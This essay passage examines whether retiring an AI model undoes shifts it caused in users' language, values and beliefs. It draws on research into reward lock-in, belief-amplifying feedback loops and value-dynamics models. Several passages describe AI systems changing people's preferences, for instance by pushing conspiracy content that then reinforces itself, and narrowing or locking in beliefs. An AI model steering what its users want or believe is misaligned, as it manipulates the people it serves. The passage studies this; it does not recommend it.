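Retiring a model removes its influence only if its successor behaves differently. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including how warm they could be. This was deliberate, but a successor can also inherit a pattern unintentionally, through the text and ratings it learns from.

At the agency where "proof" has a visible share of 61%, a new model trained on the notes to use each word as often as they do would write "proof" 61% of the time. Since the model would write 35% of the new notes, the visible share would fall to about 47%, so the word would decline. But if training made the model always choose the more common word, it would write "proof" every time, and the visible share would stay at 61% because the new assistant would support the word just as the old one had.

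Ratings can also preserve a shift. Translators who have come to see disclosure as good manners may give low marks to a new program that never mentions it. Training on those ratings would teach the program to prompt for disclosure again, and m would return without the company deciding to restore it.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that developers usually train AI as though people's preferences were fixed, although the AI can change them. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. A system trained on Bob's original preferences wouldn't show him any, while one trained on his preferences as a believer would always show him conspiracy theories, even if he later stopped believing them. Carroll and colleagues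 call this "reward lock-in".

So whether the successor undoes or prolongs a shift depends partly on when the company collected its ratings. Ratings from before the old model's release would favour the pattern from before the shift, but they may be out of date in other ways. Developers can also remove a habit on purpose, and a new model doesn't always inherit its predecessor's habits. GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do, despite all the earlier ChatGPT text online.

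### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of loop could leave a whole population certain of something false. In the paper's model, each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random errors, and tells an AI what she believes. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as new evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They become more confident, and the AI includes that added confidence in its next report, which they again treat as new evidence.

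The outcome depends on how much weight the two sides give each other. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the loop amplifies itself and people's beliefs never settle on the truth. At 1 or below, they do. For 100 people, the loop amplifies itself if both weights are above 0.1, where 1 would mean trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. For larger groups the condition looks even easier to meet, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

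They also ran a simulation in which 100 agents, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on disputed topics such as population decline. The agents consulted an "authority" that seemed to be an expert but only summarised the agents' own views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and measured how widely the ideas were spread across it. They focused mainly on concepts about morality, politics and religion.

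| Test | Result for value-laden concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5-turbo conversations | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend at three switches to a newer version | Downwards each time |
| Heavy users, before and after switches | Downwards, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

The opposite trends for the two models are hard to reconcile with a general narrowing of people's ideas. For heavy users, all six measures of diversity that the researchers tried fell, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

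The downward turns at version switches are more striking, but they have other possible explanations. If a new version is better at some tasks, people may bring it those tasks more often, which would make their messages more alike even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. Messages to a chatbot are also an indirect measure of belief, since someone who asks only about tax law this month may hold the same political views as before.

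In the simulation, the agents were told to consult the authority and how far to trust it, and they couldn't argue with friends or learn new facts. The simulation therefore shows how lock-in could happen, but provides little evidence of how likely it is among people.

Although the paper defines lock-in as irreversible, its equations imply that people could escape by ignoring the AI (λ₂ = 0). Each person would then return at once to the estimate based on her own measurements. Retraining the AI to stop learning from users (λ₁ = 0) also breaks the loop, and the old errors disappear within two rounds. No one needs to coordinate, because nobody in this model gains by agreeing with anyone else.

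Real people would probably recover more slowly than the people in the model, who each keep a separate record of what they would have believed without the AI. The participants who wrote with biased assistants couldn't recall their earlier opinions accurately. Suppose the loop has made someone as confident as if she had made 1,000 independent observations, and she has lost track of what she saw for herself. After the AI is gone, if she makes one new observation a week, she will need about 19 years to move halfway to the truth.

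### Setting the AI's influence to zero

The model of changing values by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind makes it possible to calculate how fast a shift would fade. For one person and her assistant, its equations are

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is what the person values, M is the assistant's record of those values, and E is the values that would suit current conditions. As before, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its record, while w is how fast people adapt to conditions. By default, the paper's simulations use 0.1 for α and λ, and 0.05 for w.

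Retiring the assistant sets α to zero, which leaves dV/dt = w(E − V). When conditions keep changing, the assistant adds 20 time steps of lag at the standard settings. After retirement, this extra lag halves about every 14 steps. If conditions are stable and the assistant has shifted everyone's values by the same amount, half of the shift disappears about 14 steps after retirement. If the assistant keeps running, this takes about 25 steps because it has recorded the shifted values and keeps pulling people back towards them.

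In this version of the mathematical model, retiring the AI model always reverses the shift eventually. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any temporary disturbance fades, for any positive parameter values. But the proof assumes that E stays fixed regardless of what people do. That assumption fails for conventions, since the best side of the road to drive on is whichever side others use. The mathematical model also has no tipping share, so it can't represent two stable patterns such as "proof" and "master".

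An extension comes closer by letting conditions move towards people's average values at a speed κ. If nothing else changes and α is zero, people's values and conditions drift towards each other, and the equations imply that they meet partway, leaving a share κ / (κ + w) of the original shift permanently in place.

Suppose that when an AI is retired, it has moved translators' values 10 points towards openness, while contracts and professional rules haven't changed. If those rules adapt to translators as fast as translators adapt to the rules, both settle at 5 points. If the rules had already moved 6 points by then, both would settle at 8. Retiring the AI early therefore undoes more of the shift, as it did for the word in the job notes, but here the shift shrinks gradually instead of either surviving or collapsing.

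The paper also describes an assistant with fixed values chosen by its developer, which can represent retraining a model to favour an old pattern. If the assistant gives those values the same weight as its user's, the standard settings imply that people end up halfway between the developer's values and the values that suit current conditions. They drift back once the assistant is gone, unless conditions have also changed. Retraining against a convention can reverse it permanently by pushing it past the tipping share, but in the paper's model the retraining has to continue for as long as the company wants the effect.

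In a further extension, assistants learn from each other's output, so two people who have never met can influence each other's assistants. Retiring one assistant does not remove its influence on the others.

These numbers don't predict how long a real shift would last, because the researchers chose the settings for illustration and a step could be a day or a year. They also kept the same people in the population throughout, so the model can't show newcomers learning a pattern from colleagues after the AI that started it is gone.

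### Matching the intervention to the support

The table applies when a single support sustains the pattern. If several do, an intervention has to weaken enough of them to make D negative.

| What supports the pattern | What would undo it |
|---|---|
| People need to match each other | A public date for everyone to switch, or an opposing push that takes the share below the tipping share |
| People need to match text the AI writes | Retiring the AI or making it neutral before people's own use passes the tipping share |
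| The AI praises, prompts or refuses | Retiring the AI or making it neutral, if its successor doesn't inherit the behaviour |
| People praise or blame each other | Persuading enough of them to stop, or an opposing push larger than the net gain from complying |
| People misjudge what others do or want | Accurate information about what others do and think |
| The AI tells people whose turn it is | Retiring the AI, unless people find another signal |
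| Habit or an old setting | Making people choose again, or retraining the AI to suggest the old option |
| Conviction | Arguments or experience that change people's minds |
| The AI produces the pattern by itself | Retiring or retraining the AI, with an immediate effect on new text |
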